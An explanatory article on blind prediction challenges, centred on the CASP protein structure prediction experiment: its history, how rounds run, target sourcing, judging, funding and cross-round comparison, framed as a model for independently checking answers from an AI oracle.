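# Blind prediction challenges such as CASP as a model for testing answers independently of the answerer

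## What a blind prediction challenge is and why CASP was started

A blind prediction challenge is a test in which people or computer programs commit to their answers before they can know the truth, while somebody else chooses the questions, holds the true answers and scores the results. The best-known example is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which biologists have run every two years since 1994 to test how well computers can predict the shapes of proteins. The seventeenth round collected predictions from more than 100 research centres over the summer of 2026, according to the organisers' web page, *CASP17* (Protein Structure Prediction Center, 2026).

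### Sequences and shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty kinds. Their order along the chain is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, called its structure, which biologists need to know to understand how the protein works. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that the sequence fully specifies the structure. Sequences are easy to obtain because researchers can read them off genomes in bulk.

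Determining a structure takes far more work. In X-ray crystallography, the classic laboratory method, a scientist grows crystals of the protein, exposes them to X-rays and works out the positions of the atoms from the resulting patterns. Chen writes in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that a single structure can take years. Finished structures go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that now holds more than 200,000.

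Protein structure prediction means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, without laboratory experiments on its structure. John Moult, the University of Maryland biologist who co-founded CASP, explained the difficulty in an interview with Hsu, Jang and Krishnapura (2021), in *A Deep Dive into Modeling and Mechanisms*. Suppose that each amino acid can sit in only three positions relative to its neighbours, which is an underestimate. A chain of 361 amino acids then has 3 to the power of 361 possible arrangements, as many as there are ways to fill the 361 points of a Go board with black, white or nothing. The folded chain is also only slightly more stable than the unfolded one, compared with the forces between its individual parts, so a small error in calculating those forces can be larger than the difference in stability.

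Protein structure prediction is an attractive problem for testing answers because the laboratory gets its result without consulting the predictor. X-rays scatter off the crystal in the same way whatever any program has predicted.

### Testing before 1994

For twenty years the people who built prediction methods mostly tested them themselves, on proteins whose structures they could already look up. In 1974 Peter Chou and Gerald Fasman of Brandeis University took 15 proteins of known structure and counted how often each amino acid appeared in a helix, in a flat sheet or in neither. They used these frequencies to predict a protein's local shapes, called its "secondary structure", from its sequence alone. In 1987 Fasman put the method's accuracy at about 80 percent and recalled that, on one small protein, it had got 87 percent of the helices and 95 percent of the sheets right.

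Despite those numbers, the predictions "turned out not to be very accurate", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) in its background to that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Bona Fide Predictions of Protein Secondary Structure* (Benner, Cannarozzi and colleagues, 1997), a long review of the field, reports a contest over a family of enzymes whose structure the predictors did not have. The Chou-Fasman method assigned 45 percent of positions correctly, and the top entry 69.8 percent. The exact gap may not be reliable, because the contest covered only one protein family and the top entry came from Benner's own university. But the review describes method after method, over several decades, doing well on known structures and worse on new proteins.

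The usual practice was "retrodiction", building a model of a protein whose structure was already known when the tool was applied. Around 1990, when a paper reported the "prediction" of secondary structure at 70 percent accuracy, the result was normally a retrodiction.

None of this requires dishonesty. Careful developers divided the known structures into a development set, which they used to set up their program, and a test set, which they used to measure its accuracy. Benner and colleagues point out two ways in which the test set still influences the reported results. Developers stop adjusting their program when its test score looks good, and journals prefer methods that scored well. Suppose ten groups have methods that would each get 65 percent right in the long run, but on small test sets their scores range from 60 to 70 percent by luck. If journals publish only the top few, the published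 scores will be about 70 percent for methods whose long-run accuracy is 65 percent.

New techniques in the early 1990s led to a run of reported breakthroughs that did not hold up in practical use. Lupas and colleagues write that some of them may have been "postdiction", where the predictors already knew the structure they claimed to predict. Many laboratory biochemists stopped believing any of the claims. That hurt the good methods too, because a group with a real advance could not demonstrate it in a way that sceptics would accept.

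People already knew of a remedy. In 1974 Georg Schulz, who had just solved the structure of the enzyme adenylate kinase, invited predictions of it to publish alongside his result. *Comparison of predicted and experimentally determined secondary structure of adenyl kinase* (Schulz, Barry and Friedman, 1974) reported the outcome, with Fasman's team tied for first place. A few similar contests followed, mostly with disappointing results. But a contest over one protein provides little evidence about a method, and critics objected that tests made one at a time would never add up to a statistically valid sample.

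### The first CASP

Moult complained that people who build computer models have too much leeway. In the interview with Hsu and colleagues, he described CASP as a simple way to restore the rigour of experimental science. He set out with Jan Pedersen, Richard Judson and Krzysztof Fidelis to collect a large number of blind predictions, and the four described the result in Moult, Pedersen and colleagues (1995), *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods*. They argued that the only objective way to judge a method was to make sure that predictors worked "without any knowledge of the answers".

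The organisers began by asking laboratories for proteins whose structures were about to be solved, or had been solved but not yet discussed in public. They collected 33 of these targets, CASP's word for the individual questions. Some laboratories failed to finish in time and others published without enough warning, so only 24 targets received at least one prediction. The organisers posted each sequence with an expiry date, which they moved as the laboratory work sped up or slowed down. Between March and the end of October 1994, 35 teams of predictors, the groups or programs that submit answers, sent in models.

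How hard a target is depends on what the PDB already contains, so the organisers sorted the predictions into three categories:

- Comparative modelling, for targets whose sequence clearly resembles that of a protein with a known structure. The known structure is a template, and the predictor starts by copying from it. Teams submitted 34 predictions on seven targets.
- Threading, for targets with no visible relative. The program tries the sequence against every shape in a library of known ones, in the hope that one will fit. There were 66 predictions on about 20 targets.
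- Ab initio prediction, from the sequence and general knowledge of how amino acids behave, without copying a known structure. There were 29 predictions, also on about 20 targets.

The organisers left the judging in each category to an outside team of independent scientists, called assessors, who had one month to evaluate the entries. In December 1994 everybody met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to go through the results.

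The organisers wrote that "plenty went wrong with these predictions" and considered this the main value of the exercise. Lupas and colleagues report that templates were the only reliable source of information, and that even with a template it was hard to produce a model closer to the true structure than the template itself. They call the predictions for the hardest targets essentially random. Benner and colleagues are less critical, and point to one large enzyme for which a prediction got the core of the fold right without a template, although it used the kind of method their review advocates.

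According to the 1995 paper, the first round could show little about any single method. Some teams had predicted only one target. Nobody knew beforehand how seriously the field would take the outcome, so some had put in much more effort than others. The assessors worked out their criteria as they went. Four ab initio predictors whom the organisers regarded as key did not take part; two declined, and two agreed but sent nothing. The organisers therefore asked readers not to use the results to condemn or exalt any particular group. They still concluded that any algorithm with a claim to predictive ability should have to prove it in this way. The first round supports that conclusion better than it supports any ranking, because it compared a whole field's published optimism with what the field could do on demand. Moult later told Chen that without such clear results the field would have stayed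 for years with ideas that were "duds".

### Three kinds of test

A retrospective benchmark uses questions whose answers are already public. For example, a group takes 100 proteins from the PDB, withholds their structures from its program, runs the program and counts the successes. Because the group withholds the structures itself, outsiders have to trust that the program had no access to them.

A benchmark split by date is stricter. Suppose the group trains its program only on structures released before January 2024 and tests it on those released afterwards. If the dates are right, the program cannot have memorised the test structures. But the people running the test in 2025 have access to the answers. They can try twenty versions of the program and report the best one, and they decide what counts as data from before the cut-off. The selection effect that Benner and colleagues described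 is therefore still present.

In a prospective blind test, the group submits its model on 1 May, and the laboratory publishes the structure in July. Making more versions in June won't help, because the group can't change the model it submitted.

"Prospective" and "blind" are separate requirements. A test is prospective if the predictions are fixed before the true answer is public, and blind if the predictor has no access to that answer when submitting the prediction. If a friend in the laboratory shows a predictor the unpublished structure before she submits, the test is still prospective but not blind. Leakage is any route by which information about the answer reaches the predictor before the deadline. Benner and colleagues use "bona fide" for the stricter case in which the prediction is made before anyone has the structure. The first CASP included both targets of that kind and structures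 that were finished but unpublished. Unfinished structures, unlike finished ones, cannot leak, but they may not be solved in time to score the predictions.

### Four separations

A test is answer-independent when the answerer cannot influence the questions, the true answers or the scoring. Even with a fixed date, a test is not trustworthy if the answerer can influence any of these. In practice, answer-independence means keeping four jobs separate: picking the questions, holding the true answers, answering, and scoring.

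A predictor who chooses her own targets can pick proteins with a close template, copy most of the shape from it, and truthfully report an excellent average. In CASP, the selection starts with laboratories that chose their proteins for their own reasons. A weaker form of the problem remains wherever predictors may skip targets, since two groups' averages then cover different sets of targets.

A predictor who holds the true answer can copy it. Benner and colleagues describe a stranger case from the first CASP. Students on a protein-design course had designed a sequence to fold into a barrel of eight repeated units. Several prediction programs predicted the parts of such a barrel very accurately, but when the protein was made, it evidently did not form the barrel. The programs and the students had used much the same rules, and the rules were wrong for this sequence. If the students' design had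 served as the true answer, the programs would have scored very well. Having someone else hold the answer is therefore not enough if that person reached it by the predictor's own reasoning.

The entry must also come from whoever gets the credit for it. On one target in the 2020 round, Lupas and colleagues found that 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups had submitted the output of a single public prediction server as their best answer, occasionally with small changes. The scores were accurate, but for most of those groups they measured somebody else's program. An answerer who can pass a question to a better answerer, or have a human expert quietly repair the result, can earn a score that does not measure its own ability.

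Predictors should not score their own predictions, because they could choose definitions that favor them after seeing the answer. Benner and colleagues compared two published laboratory structures of proteins that differed by only one amino acid. The structures were indistinguishable by eye, but the official descriptions of which parts were helix and which were sheet agreed at only 73 percent of positions. The reviewers then made up a description that was badly wrong, with helices where the protein has sheets, and it also scored 73 percent.

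CASP's organisers had reason to worry about this because they came from the field they were testing. The 1995 paper even uses the phrase "us predictors". They therefore handed the judging to outsiders. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, say that this keeps the organisers' biases out of the outcome, and that assessors do not learn which team is which until they have presented their results to one another. People call CASP double-blind because the predictors cannot see the structures and the assessors cannot see the teams' names. Assessors also may not compete in the parts they judge.

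### From protein shapes to an oracle

A structure prediction program takes a question and returns an answer. An AI system that only answers questions is called an oracle. A general oracle would take questions about medicine, engineering or next year's economy as well as proteins, and people would most want to ask it the ones they could not answer themselves. They could ask it to explain its reasoning, but the explanation would come from the same system as the answer, and it could be persuasive even if the answer were wrong. Moult and his colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem in 1994. Their field had many confident answers and no good way to tell which ones to believe, but crystallographers could settle the matter by experiment. Can a blind prediction challenge also tell us whether an AI's answers are right?

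## How a round is run, from the call for targets to the published results

A CASP round lasts from spring to the end of the year, and the journal papers about it come out roughly a year later. Five organisers run it, including Moult and Fidelis from the original 1994 team, and a centre at the University of California, Davis handles the data. The rules described here are those of CASP17 (2026), and the figures for a completed round come from CASP16 (2024). Many of the rules prevent problems that are not obvious at first.

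### Asking for targets

As in 1994, a round begins with a request to laboratories for targets. For CASP17, laboratories could offer targets until 10 July 2026 and had to send the finished structures by 1 September. In return, CASP invites the laboratories to co-author papers in a special journal issue. Laboratories provided 1,300 targets this way in the first sixteen rounds.

A laboratory can offer a target by filling in a web form, sending an email, or ticking a "CASP target" box when it deposits a structure in the PDB, which then holds the structure back for eight weeks. According to CASP's *Target Submission Form*, the organisers reply within three days. They ask for at least a month between the offer and any public release, so that the structure doesn't come out while people are still predicting it.

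Organisers can send a target's sequence to predictors long before they receive its structure. According to conference slides by Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, only about 20 percent of the structures in CASP16 arrived with the offer of a target, compared with the usual 40 to 50 percent. The organisers therefore had few answers that they could leak early in the season. They had almost 80 percent of the structures by 1 August and received the last one on 15 September.

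### Experts and servers

Anyone may enter, and registration for CASP17 opened on 31 March. CASP's *Registration Instructions* divide entrants into two classes. Regular groups, also called expert or human groups, may combine human knowledge with any software and usually get two weeks per target. Servers are programs that receive the sequence automatically and must return their models within 72 hours, without human intervention.

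The division separates a program's own score from that of a biologist who has repaired its output. For much of CASP's history the experts did better than the servers, but *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the highest-scoring single entry on individual proteins in CASP16 was a server. A biologist who wants to use such a program learns far more from that result than from a mixed ranking. But the rule rests partly on trust, since three days is enough time to tidy up a model by hand.

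Some predictions are clearly submitted without human intervention. At the CASP16 conference, Kryshtafovych showed an exchange with an entrant after the system rejected his model of a very large complex. The organisers asked whether he had looked at his prediction, which resembled a ball of yarn. He had not, because he ran an automatic server and had only noticed the rejection in his logs.

Two weeks before the CASP17 season, the organisers began a "dry run" to check that the servers could receive questions and return answers in the right format. Without this test, a good program could lose its score because of a failed connection. They also stopped accepting predictions by email, so entrants had to use a web form or a direct link between computers.

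### The prediction season

The first targets went out in the week of 27 April. The Protein Structure Prediction Center emailed entrants to announce three protein targets for that week, one a day from Tuesday to Thursday, and ten targets made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that can fold into shapes of its own. The RNA targets were for servers only, and most were open for two days. The organisers had decided to shorten the window because laboratories can solve some RNA structures quickly, and an answer might get out while predictions were still being accepted.

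According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, new targets appear on working days at about 9:30 a.m. Pacific time, and predictions are due by 9:00 on the day a target expires. Servers get at most three targets a day, and expert groups usually get one or two. A faster pace would push the expert groups to skip targets, which would make their average scores hard to compare.

A group may normally submit up to five models per target, and it marks one of them as its first choice. Suppose a group's program produces 100 different shapes for a protein, exactly one of which is right, and the group can't tell which. If it could submit all 100, it would always include the right one. If it picks five at random, it has a 5% chance of including the right one, and a 1% chance that its first choice is right. Entrants use nearly the whole allowance. By early June, CASP17 had received 25,945 submissions, of which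 5,668 were first choices.

To keep laboratories from getting around that limit by entering under several names, CASP generally allows a person to join only one regular group and one server group. Anyone who wants to join more has to explain why by email, for instance because the laboratory is testing two quite different methods. The organisers and assessors review the case again later and can disqualify extra groups that turn out not to differ.

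In CASP16, 110 research groups from 22 countries entered 200 methods and made over 128,000 submissions. The assessors judged them on 101 targets from 56 laboratories in 15 countries. CASP17 had 269 registered groups in early June, made up of 195 expert groups and 74 servers. That figure counts registered rather than active groups, so it doesn't show growth over CASP16's 200 methods. The CASP17 season closed on 11 September, eleven days later than planned.

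### Asking the same question three times

Many proteins work in complexes, which are several chains fitted together. To model a complex, a predictor needs to know its stoichiometry, which is how many copies of each chain it contains. Until 2024 the organisers provided this information. A biologist studying a new complex often does not know it, so the test was easier than the real task.

For CASP16 the organisers released the same complex in three stages, adding information each time. The slides by Kryshtafovych give the schedule:

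- Day 0: The organisers release the sequences without the stoichiometry.
- Day 3: The servers' models are due.
- Day 14: The expert groups' models are due at 9:00. Half an hour later the organisers release the target again, this time with the stoichiometry.
- Day 17: The servers' second models are due. A separate team publishes its own models from ColabFold, a public prediction server, along with the data it built them from.
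- Day 28: The second stage closes. The organisers hand out about 8,000 ready-made models of the complex, and the third stage begins. So does a side contest in picking the best of the 8,000.
- Day 31: The picks are due.
- Day 35: The third and last set of models is due.

*Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 of the 40 protein complexes in CASP16 went through the first two stages. The other ten did not, because the laboratories could not wait that long.

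Comparing the first two stages shows how much not knowing the stoichiometry hurts predictions. A group that fails on day 14 but succeeds on day 28 could fit the chains together only once it knew how many there were. For about 70 percent of targets, many groups worked out the right number themselves, usually from related complexes with known structures.

The third stage tests whether a program fails because it never generates the right shape or because it generates that shape and then chooses another. The MassiveFold team produced the 8,000 models by running AlphaFold, the prediction program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, thousands of times with varied settings. If programs were failing because they did not search widely enough, these candidates should have helped. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the candidates generally did not lead to better models, though some of the weaker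 groups improved.

The side contest suggests that picking the best model is also hard. For almost every complex, at least one group chose a model close to the best available, but no group did so consistently. For single proteins, AlphaFold's own confidence scores were a better guide than the best outside method, with a typical loss of about 0.02 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05.

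The ColabFold data served as a further control. Many programs start from an alignment, a table of related sequences lined up position by position, and a group can do well simply because its alignment is better. The organisers asked these groups for an extra "model 6", built from ColabFold's alignment instead of their own. Differences between the groups' sixth models must then come from something other than the alignment.

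They used the same approach on drug-like molecules. Predictors first estimated how tightly 140 of them bind to their proteins, then tried again on 110 of those after seeing the experimental structures. Their estimates did not improve, so something other than not knowing the structures was limiting their accuracy.

These comparisons are flawed because the later stages bring more time as well as more information. An expert group that improves between day 14 and day 28 may have done so because it learned the stoichiometry or because it had two more weeks to work. The servers give a cleaner comparison, since they have three days at each of the first two stages.

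CASP17 kept the first two stages and merged the third into the second. The organisers released every protein target without stoichiometry, then released the complexes again with it. The MassiveFold models followed three days later, while the expert groups were still working. This saves a week per target, but the expert groups' second-stage models may now benefit from both the stoichiometry and the MassiveFold models, and the two effects can no longer be separated. The effect of the stoichiometry can still be isolated for the servers, because their deadline passes before the MassiveFold models come out.

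### Judging the models

As structures come in, the centre at Davis compares every model with the laboratory's result. In CASP16 it used about 20 measures, down from more than 30 in the round before. It posts the results, without the groups' names, on a password-protected site, and the assessors then continue the evaluation.

Scores alone are not enough to judge the models. Kryshtafovych showed a physically absurd RNA model in which atoms collided in 541,980 places. It still scored 0.736 on a measure of how well the chains fit together, while the model at the top of the same list scored 0.350. An expert has to notice such faults, so the assessors may add their own measures. A new measure can make a field look better or worse than it did two years earlier, so where possible the assessors also apply the previous round's criteria to show readers the effect of the change.

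This freedom makes it more important that assessors do not compete in what they judge. If predictors could contact them, every group would have a reason to argue for the measure on which it does best. CASP17 entrants had to send questions to the organisers' email address rather than to the assessors. If assessors saw the groups' names, they might look harder for merit in a famous laboratory's models. In CASP16 they did not learn the names until their autumn meeting, listed as "open cards" in the calendar.

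CAPRI, a sister challenge on how molecules fit together, also evaluates CASP's targets that are complexes. It applies the criteria it has used since it began, while CASP's criteria can change with the assessors. Two teams also separately judged the RNA models in CASP16.

### Saying how it was done

Every group has to submit an abstract describing its method. For CASP17 these were due in early September, after the predictions were in but before anybody had seen the results, which makes it harder to invent an explanation for a success afterwards. A group without an abstract gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference, because the organisers want the field to learn from whatever worked.

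An abstract is only a summary, however. It does not let an outsider run the program again.

Under a policy that CASP published for the 2018 round, a group can apply to enter anonymously. CASP allows this to attract newcomers who might fear a public failure. Anonymous groups write two abstracts, a normal one that usually stays private and one without identifying details. The organisers still name the top performers. If an anonymous group publishes a paper about its own CASP performance, the organisers treat that as permission to reveal its results, so that readers can compare the paper with the record. Without this rule, a company could enter anonymously, stay silent about a poor result and advertise a good one that nobody could check.

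### The conference and the papers

CASP17's results were due online one day before the conference in Rome at the end of November. The organisers invite speakers both for accuracy and for interesting methods. In the protein structure session at the 2024 conference, the assessors spoke for 70 minutes before any predictor did, according to CASP's programme.

*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, is an early report of the CASP17 results. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and stoichiometry prediction. For protein complexes, including those with antibodies and other immune molecules, it led both in the first stage and in the two stages combined. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and picks among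 their results. The news came from the Tianjin centre, which was part of the winning team. The article gives rankings but not the accuracy of the models, and a team can rank first in a category where everyone did badly.

A more considered assessment comes later. For CASP16, it appeared in a special issue of the journal *Proteins* dated January 2026, thirteen months after the conference. In the issue's overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that progress seems "to have stalled" after two rounds of enormous gains. For single proteins, they think most models already agree with experiment about as well as the experiments allow. They don't think this explains the poor results for RNA, where the newer AI methods did no better than traditional ones and both did very badly without a template.

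### Who pays for the test

These rules keep predictors away from the judging, but they do not address the organisers' need for money, which became urgent in 2025.

CASP had long relied on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2023), shows $638,990 for that year. In 2024 the organisers asked NIH to renew the grant, but by July 2025 the money had run out and officials had given them no assurance of renewal. The two researchers who ran the program were about to lose their jobs. The university's emergency support would end on 8 August, according to a news report that a user copied to the message board of Rosetta@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to protein research.

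Later that month, the same forum carried news that Moult had told the news outlet STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift, enough for about twelve months. Nobody disclosed the amount. Twelve months of funding from the summer of 2025 would have ended before the CASP17 conference, so the gift alone probably did not cover the whole round. The CASP17 web pages still name an NIH institute as sponsor, but the 2018 pages have the same line, so this is weak evidence that the grant was restored.

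DeepMind makes AlphaFold, and most of the methods in CASP16 used some version of it, so the company paid for a test of its own technology. CASP17 also lists John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, on its scientific advisory board, with Google DeepMind as his affiliation. That affiliation is out of date. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* reported in July 2026 that he had announced his move to Anthropic, another AI company, and that Google had broken up the AlphaFold team. But he was at DeepMind when the gift was made public, and he had given the first keynote at the 2024 conference. Another board member, David Baker of the University of Washington, also has a stake because he builds prediction programs.

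A donor's gift could influence a round even if nobody falsifies a score. The organisers decide which categories to run, which targets to accept and whom to invite to speak. They also choose the assessors, one of whom works at the same university as an organiser. Organisers who may need a second gift have a reason to avoid offending the first donor, and they could do so through many small decisions that no outsider would question.

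CASP has strong safeguards against biased scoring. The true answers come from dozens of laboratories that DeepMind does not control, and the assessors do not see the predictors' names. Kryshtafovych and colleagues state that the CASP16 models, results and published targets are free to download, and that the evaluation software is free or available on request, so a rival who suspected favouritism could recalculate the scores.

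The organisers' conduct since the gift is also reassuring. In their overview of CASP16, finished in October 2025, they report mixed results for AlphaFold3, the latest version. It was slightly behind the best server on single proteins and well short of a solution for RNA, but ahead of every entrant at placing drug-like molecules on proteins. For CASP17 they told laboratories that a protein AlphaFold3 could already model well was probably too easy. If anything, this works against the donor, because targets chosen for one program's failures will make that program look worse than its rivals.

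It would still be better if CASP had several sponsors and published the size and terms of each gift. Concern about funding is strongest over the choice of targets, because anyone can check how a model scored on a target, but the published data do not show which targets the organisers turned down, or why.

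## How to find questions and choose among them

A protein can serve as a CASP target for only a short time. Its structure has to be nearly finished, because the organisers need the answer by the end of the season. It also has to be unpublished, and the laboratory solving it has to agree to keep it out of papers, preprints, conference talks and the PDB until the predictions are in. The organisers don't solve structures themselves, so every round depends on what other scientists happen to be working on.

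### Where targets come from

A laboratory that agrees to wait risks a competitor publishing first. This happened to one CASP17 target the day after its release, and the organisers had to cancel it. In return, the laboratory gets the co-authorship mentioned earlier and sometimes a check on its own work. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that predicted structures are now good enough to reveal small errors in experimental ones. In CASP16, an assessor used predictions to suggest possible improvements to three laboratories' structures.

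The organisers look for donors where laboratories already deposit their results. The PDB's form has a tick box for donors, and in March 2026 the PDB's Japanese site also published the request for CASP17, in PDBj's *Call for Targets*.

Finding target proteins used to be much harder. In the early rounds, according to Moult and colleagues, the organisers canvassed individual laboratories around the world, each of which could usually offer only one protein.

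Structural genomics solved this problem for about a decade. In 2000 the NIH began to fund centres that determined protein structures in bulk. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* reports that the centres had produced more than 4,800 structures by the end of the programme's second phase, and that 85 percent of these had no close relative among the known structures. Such proteins make good targets because predictors can't copy a template. The centres and similar projects supplied more than half of the targets in 2004 and nearly all of them in 2006. They finished the structures before the organisers released the sequences, so no target was lost because a laboratory was late.

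The 2006 round of CASP had more questions than some predictors wanted. Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues (2007) report in *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities at the protein structure prediction center* that the organisers received over 150 sequences and chose 104 as targets. About half of the predictors the organisers polled were happy with 100 or more targets, but many of the others felt that a human expert could not do good work on so many in three months. For the next round, the organisers planned to give automated servers all the targets and human experts a subset of 50 to 60.

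The NIH programme had ended by the 2016 round, and CASP went back to individual laboratories for structures. In 2022, according to *Protein target highlights in CASP15*, 48 groups in 14 countries suggested 103 structures. The organisers released 98 of them, so they turned away at most one in twenty. They had been able to be more selective in 2006, when they turned away about a third of the offers.

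Drug companies are the newest source of questions. CASP had tested predictions of how small molecules attach to proteins since 2022, but mostly with molecules that happened to be in donated structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that none of the eight proteins in CASP16 that came with such molecules was directly relevant to drug design. For the same round, Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia provided about 230 structures of drug-like molecules attached to proteins of interest to the industry. About four-fifths of these involve a single protein, autotaxin, so they show much more about variation between molecules than between proteins.

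### What the supply leaves out

CASP's targets are not a random sample of the molecules in nature, partly because someone must have determined each target's structure. Of the 101 targets in CASP16, 48 came from X-ray crystallography and 49 from cryo-electron microscopy, in which scientists freeze many copies of a molecule and combine their images. Only two came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures molecules in solution and works better for flexible ones.

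Prediction programs may be weakest on flexible molecules. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that predictors did particularly badly on the only NMR target among the single proteins. Many predicted a helix where the experiment found a flexible loop. The assessors think the helix might be a real alternative shape of the same protein, which would make the "wrong" answers partly right. One protein can't settle whether the programs are weaker on flexible molecules, but the assessors also suspect that AlphaFold is biased towards orderly shapes because it learned from mostly orderly structures. CASP's targets pass through the same experimental filter as AlphaFold's training data, so even a perfectly blind test reveals little about proteins that rarely get through it.

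Other kinds of protein do become targets, but only in small numbers. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that programs model proteins embedded in cell membranes as accurately as other proteins, but they had only 15 examples from three rounds. They had too few proteins with hardly any known relatives to tell whether accuracy drops sharply for them.

What laboratories choose to study also shapes the test. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists all 40 complexes assessed, 17 of which contain a viral protein. All five ordinary antibodies on the list are attached to viral proteins. A high score on these five is useful to someone studying infections, but it provides no direct evidence about antibodies that attach to human proteins, as many antibody drugs do. The 2020 round was similarly lopsided. All but two of its crystal structures came from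 viruses, bacteria and other simple organisms, according to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*.

A single laboratory that contributes many targets can fill much of a category. CASP's *Target List* (2026) has 66 entries that contain RNA or DNA. At least 17 involve introns, stretches of RNA that get cut out of a longer molecule, and four are mutants of the same RNA enzyme. The first seven are artificial designs. A program that handles introns well will do better on this list than on a more varied one, and one that gets the RNA enzyme wrong may be penalized four times for the same mistake.

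Assessors sometimes narrow the set of targets further. According to *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, the RNA and DNA assessors left some molecules out of their assessment of single chains, including six simple double helices and a very short piece held in shape by a protein. These exclusions are sensible, since almost any program can draw a double helix. But dropping targets after the answers are in can change the ranking, even by accident. It's safer to write the exclusion rules beforehand, and assessors should at least name every excluded target and give the reason, as the CASP16 assessors did.

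### Comparing one round with another

The difficulty of the questions changes with the supply. CASP scores many proteins in parts, called evaluation units, and graders used to call a part "template-free" if they found no known structure to copy from. This applied to 13 of 164 parts in 2008, according to *Incorporation of Local Structural Preference Potential Improves Fold Recognition*, and to 39 of 109 in 2022, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*.

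Suppose a program scores 90 on proteins with a template and 30 on proteins without one. It would average 85 on the 2008 mixture and 69 on the 2022 mixture. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the program had become much worse, although it had not changed.

The obvious remedy is to grade targets by difficulty and compare results within each grade, but by 2020 CASP's grades had become a poor guide to difficulty. For most of its history CASP graded targets by the available templates, as in the three categories of 1994. By 2020 the graders also used the predictors' results. *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14* lists an "easy" protein for which only two models scored above 70 out of 100 on the usual measure of accuracy, and a "hard" one for which 83 models did.

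In CASP16, Yuan and colleagues found no significant link between template availability and model quality, so they classified targets by how well the models scored. For each target, they took the score that only the best 5 percent of models exceeded, plotted it against the size of the protein, and drew a line by hand. Targets below the line counted as difficult. This method helps identify groups that do well where most others fail, but it can't show whether the field has improved, because a target that everyone learns to solve moves from "difficult" to "easy".

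The size of a question can also depend on how well the predictors do. CASP scores two neighbouring parts of a protein together if most groups get their arrangement right, and separately if most get it wrong. When the parts are scored separately, the single-protein score does not count mistakes in their arrangement. The questions therefore get larger as programs improve.

To compare 2022 with 2024, the CASP16 assessors used ColabFold as a baseline, a standard program run on both sets of targets. ColabFold is a public server that also supplied the control data for CASP16. If its score rises between rounds, the targets have probably become easier. The results below are averages for the best group and for ColabFold. Single proteins are scored from 0 to 100 on backbone accuracy, and complexes from 0 to 1 on how well the chains fit together.

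| Targets | Best group, 2022 | Best group, 2024 | ColabFold, 2022 | ColabFold, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 71.6 | 77.4 | 64.7 | 72.2 |
| Complexes without antibodies | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Complexes with antibodies | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The best score on single proteins rose by almost six points, but this overstates progress because ColabFold's score rose by more than seven. On ordinary complexes both rose by 0.04. The best score on antibody targets understates progress. It fell slightly while ColabFold's fell sharply, so the targets had evidently become much harder, at least for ColabFold, and the best group nearly held its level.

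The assessors then paired each 2024 target with a 2022 target on which ColabFold had done about equally well. For single proteins, the average score of the best models was 80.8 in 2022 and 81.0 in 2024, so almost no progress remained. For ordinary complexes, the average rose from 0.67 to 0.72, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 29 percent of the time if the field had not improved.

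In another check, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 2022 complexes that matched the difficulty of the 2024 set. Very few of these samples had better models than the 2024 round, and the assessors concluded that progress had been measurable but moderate. They also note that more groups beat ColabFold in 2024, which by itself makes a very good best model more likely. In their overview of the round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that some of the gain on complexes may come from slightly easier targets. The evidence supports a small improvement on complexes, but not a confident estimate of its size.

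The baseline is also flawed, because ColabFold received newer databases and newer versions of the AlphaFold networks it runs between the two rounds. Part of its higher score may come from these updates rather than from easier targets, in which case the correction hides some real progress. A designer who wants to compare rounds should keep one copy of a program and its databases and never update either.

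### Leaving out what AlphaFold3 can already do

The organisers' rule of thumb for CASP17 is that a protein AlphaFold3 models well is probably too easy, and they told laboratories that they want proteins it struggles with.

The case for this rule is strong because a question that everybody gets right can't show which method is better. It still requires a laboratory to withhold its result for some weeks and every entrant to do some work. In CASP16, the best models had the correct overall fold for every protein, and nearly all groups did well on most of them. The Protein Structure Prediction Center says its main goal for the round is to bring about breakthroughs where current AI methods have yet to deliver, such as antibodies, RNA and molecules with several shapes. The organisers admit that this narrower focus makes good targets harder to find.

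But a test made up of hard cases no longer estimates how accurate a program is on ordinary proteins. Suppose that 80 percent of the proteins biologists ask about are easy, and a program gets 95 percent of those right. The other 20 percent are hard, and it gets 30 percent of those right. Its overall success rate is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 30% = 76% + 6% = 82%.

A program that scores 30 percent on a test with only hard cases may score higher on one that includes easier cases. Both scores are correct, but a biologist who gives up on the program because of the 30 percent has made a mistake.

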